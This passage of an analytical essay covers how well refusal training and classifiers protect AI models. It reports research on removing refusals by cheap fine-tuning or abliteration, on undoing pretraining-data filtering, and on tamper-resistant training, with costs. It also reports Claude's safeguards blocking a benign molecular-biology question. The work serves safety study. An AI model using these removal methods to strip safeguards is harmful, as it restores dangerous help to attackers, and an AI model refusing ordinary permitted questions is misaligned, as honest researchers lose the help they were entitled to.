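Which case is closest to reality probably depends on the attack. A question that looks innocent may get past both the model and the classifier. A dangerous request hidden in elaborate instructions may get past the model but be more likely to trigger the classifier. Refusal training then helps the classifier, because it forces the attacker to write something unusual. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues,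 two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

Trained refusals also cover subjects that classifiers don't. For example, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers exclude most fraud and scams. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the excluded subjects, but where no classifier exists, refusal training is the main barrier during the conversation.

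Both readings are partly right. Developers don't trust refusal training alone with their most dangerous capabilities, and the published comparisons suggest they are right not to. But this applies to today's refusals and doesn't show that better training would fail. Layered defence is also a sound principle, though it can't show that a particular layer is useful, because a very weak layer would add almost nothing to a strong one.

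### A test that would separate the layers

Experts could settle much of this by attacking four versions of the same model: one with only refusal training, one with only classifiers, one with both, and one with neither. The table gives invented times for finding a universal jailbreak under two assumptions about how the layers work.

| Version | Classifiers do nearly all the work | Refusals and classifiers reinforce each other |
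|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | No jailbreak needed | No jailbreak needed |
| Refusal training only | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Classifiers only | 95 hours | 30 hours |
| Both | 100 hours | 100 hours |

Only the third row distinguishes the two cases. A developer that compares its trained model with and without classifiers will get 5 hours and 100 hours either way, and may conclude that the refusals hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues added classifiers only to a model that had already learned to refuse, so their comparison can't distinguish the two cases either.

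Different teams of equal skill would need to attack each version from scratch, because reusing jailbreaks written for one version would favour the others. The versions with classifiers should also block the same share of harmless requests, since otherwise a stricter threshold could look like a better combination of layers. The system should record what every layer would have done with each attempt, even after one of them has blocked it. If it records only the first layer to act, requests that the model would have refused anyway will be counted as successes for an input classifier.

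Anthropic already has most of what it needs. Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, so attacks on it would show how well the trained refusals work alone against cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also uses helpful-only models to generate training data, and it could fill in the third row by putting Fable 5's classifiers around one of them. That test would have to be closed, because the model would give dangerous help to anyone who got past the classifiers.

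The test would also need a model trained to refuse by another method, such as supervised fine-tuning alone, to show whether RLHF in particular made the difference. If the complete system took just as long to break with that model, refusal training would still have helped, but RLHF would not have been essential to it.

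## Attackers who can change the model's weights

Someone who has a model's weights can avoid most of the protections on a hosted model. Classifiers are separate software that the attacker doesn't have to run, and no company monitors the attacker's use. Only the refusals are part of the model, and the attacker can remove them with further training.

Resisting prompts and resisting modification are different properties. A jailbreaker has to find an input $x'$ that gets a harmful answer while the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. An attacker who can change the weights to $\theta+\delta$ can then ask the plain question $x$. A model could withstand every prompt anyone writes and still comply after a small change $\delta$. Every open-weight model is exposed to this attack, as is a hosted model if the company lets customers fine-tune it or if someone steals the weights.

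### Why refusals are cheap to remove

In the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, a reward gap of one point with $\beta = 0.1$ adds 10 to the log-odds of refusing. A jailbreaker needs to find wording for which the network adds much less. An attacker who can change the weights can try to remove the increase for every request at once. If this succeeds, the harmful answers return, because refusal training made them rare without removing the knowledge behind them.

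Samyak Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's existing abilities unchanged and adds a thin "wrapper" around them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this description.

Teaching a model to refuse takes a lot of data because the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Removing refusals doesn't require that distinction. A few examples of compliance with different harmful requests have little in common except the compliance, so training can probably fit them most easily by making the model more willing to comply in general. Shallow refusals are even easier to remove because only the first few words of the answer need to change.

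Attackers can also edit activations without any further training, by permanently erasing the refusal direction. People call the result an "abliterated" model.

### What removal has cost

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This cost less than $0.20 and did not require access to the weights. A small Llama 2 chat model, which had gone through RLHF on safety data, lost most of its refusals after training on at most 100 examples. The test covered 330 instructions in 11 prohibited categories, so the change extended well beyond the examples.

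A company that offers fine-tuning can screen what customers upload, but Qi and colleagues got much the same result with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic. They also found that popular instruction datasets with no harmful purpose weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on seven chat models, each fine-tuned three times on each dataset by training a small set of added parameters. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Two similar datasets, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, weakened refusals in 18 and 15 runs respectively. Data for a single task, such as school mathematics, mostly made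 little difference.

When the researchers trained all of a model's weights, compliance reached 41% to 84%. Repeating the run with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points, so a business that tests one fine-tuned copy can't assume the next will behave the same way. A simple classifier could still detect from the models' activations that a request was harmful, but that information no longer led to a refusal.

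Someone who wants to weaken a model's refusals can choose the training data to do so. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that a thousand samples with harmless content are enough, although the researchers constructed those samples for this purpose.

The leading open-weight models are much larger than most of the models in these experiments. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing them at one byte each would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, so few people could retrain it at home. Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The one such model in the November study lost fewer of its refusals than the others, with compliance of 11% to 22%, but one model can't establish a rule.

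Most attackers don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because one person can do it and share the edited copy. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reports on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that compared major closed and open-weight models. All the models performed poorly, and the abliterated ones, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, had almost no guardrails.

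### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build refusals, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge, so deeply into a model that fine-tuning can't easily undo them. In outline, tamper-resistant training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary work. The second is large if the model becomes unsafe after some change $\delta$ to its weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer simulates during training. This is adversarial training with attacks on the weights instead of the prompt.

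Training a model to withstand a set $\Delta$ of weight changes may not protect it from a real attacker, who can choose a change outside $\Delta$. The best-known method, TAR, appeared to work at first. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later evaluations, led by Che and Qi, found that it struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run. They did test circuit breakers, which quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. They say a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have generally been enough to undo existing methods.

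Fine-tuning also removes circuit breakers, which don't use preference data, so this problem isn't specific to RLHF. It seems to affect any method that trains a model not to use knowledge it still has.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous facts. Developers can try to keep it from learning them by filtering the pretraining data, but filtering isn't preference training and doesn't teach the model to refuse anything.

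O'Brien's team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded all of those documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

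The team measured the effect with exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. The standard exam is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which a model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance in that format. They were no worse at unrelated subjects.

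The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text that had disabled circuit breakers restored none of the missing knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs around $50. O'Brien's team agrees that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. It expects the obstacle to be data, because the dataset and exam used in the experiments cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The need for data hinders attackers most when the material is rare or secret.

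Filtered models can still use information they are given, and they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences survived an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with each question. This matters less for simple facts, since an attacker who has found the passage can read it. It matters more if the model can combine many passages into a plan that the attacker couldn't have worked out.

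Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted prompts less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because much of the skill is ordinary programming.

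Filtering pretraining data can leave a model with some harmful capabilities even before anyone attacks it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. If guessing would score 25%, for example, a model that had scored 40% would drop to 35%.

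### Filtering viruses from biological models

Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering training data for protein models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. Developers usually release these models openly, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. The team trained versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

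The filtering was selective. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The largest unfiltered model scored higher than the smallest on both viral and non-viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the filtered model made 99% of that improvement, but for viral proteins it made only 36%.

However, most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the scores for the influenza family barely changed. One reason is that ESM-2 was already better at retroviruses, so its performance there could drop further.

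Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 calculations, which is less than 0.5% of what pretraining took by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token.

| Safeguard | What undid it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Ten harmful examples | Under $0.20 |
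| Filtered biology text in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model | 305 million tokens of similar text | $50, and under $100 in any case |
| Filtered viral proteins in a 3-billion-parameter protein model | The missing proteins | $47 to $79 |

The costs don't include finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public. They rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think they could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured how well the models predicted proteins, not their ability to cause harm, so it is unknown how much danger the filtering removed or the fine-tuning restored.

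AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is effective and selective but not necessarily durable. It notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. On this evidence, that justification is weak when anyone can download the missing data for free. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI coding agents can help people remove such safeguards, so attackers' lack of technical skill will offer less protection than it used to.

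### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. It failed about twice as many tasks as a result, but kept roughly five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

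Moonshot AI probably didn't filter the pretraining data. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining should still be in the model. An attacker might recover the missing 9.5 points by training the model on hacking material, as fine-tuning did for the biology models, but this is a guess until someone tries it. Retraining a model of this size would cost far more than $100.

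Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the danger before release and accepting a lower score. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this frankness unusual for a model launch. But a model that passes 81% of a hacking test is still a capable hacking tool, and the curbs would hinder an attacker only on the hardest tasks.

### How long a hosted model's refusals matter

If Claude or GPT refuses an attacker, the attacker can use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. In the earlier formula for uplift, $u = (1-\tau)c - b$, that model's ability is the minimum value of $b$, the ability of the attacker's next-best tool. Refusals on a hosted model prevent serious harm only while the hosted model can do something dangerous that the open one can't.

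Estimates of that period vary. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. In July, AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so the private tests may measure the lag more accurately.

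An open model a few months behind the best closed model can be much less capable. AISI says that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, an open model four months behind could complete tasks half as long as the best closed model could, and one ten months behind could complete tasks about 18% as long.

Suppose a new closed model is the first that could help a small group cause mass deaths, and its refusals and classifiers never fail. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, those safeguards will have delayed the danger by only six months, even if every other hosted model also refuses perfectly. The delay is much more useful if governments and companies spend it fixing software, screening orders for dangerous DNA or preparing treatments.

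Attackers can already carry out damaging cyberattacks with open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce. An attacker doesn't need the best model for this, and refusals on Claude would not have stopped these attacks.

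The lag also depends partly on the safeguards of closed models. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If such copying is an important reason that open models keep up with closed ones, blocking it would lengthen the lag. Developers of open models can lengthen the lag for particular dangers by filtering their training data, which may work better for rare biological knowledge than for hacking.

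Where open models are already as capable as hosted ones, strict safeguards on hosted models mostly inconvenience honest users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher testing models with a question about processing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked the question, but all four open-weight models tested answered it. An expert scored the best of those answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test used only one question and one judge, but a malicious user could have switched models as easily as the researcher did.

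Releasing weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and put it back behind a new classifier, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the risk of misuse becomes "persistent and irreversible" as open models get better at hacking. If someone finds a cheap way to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot removed, it will work on every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
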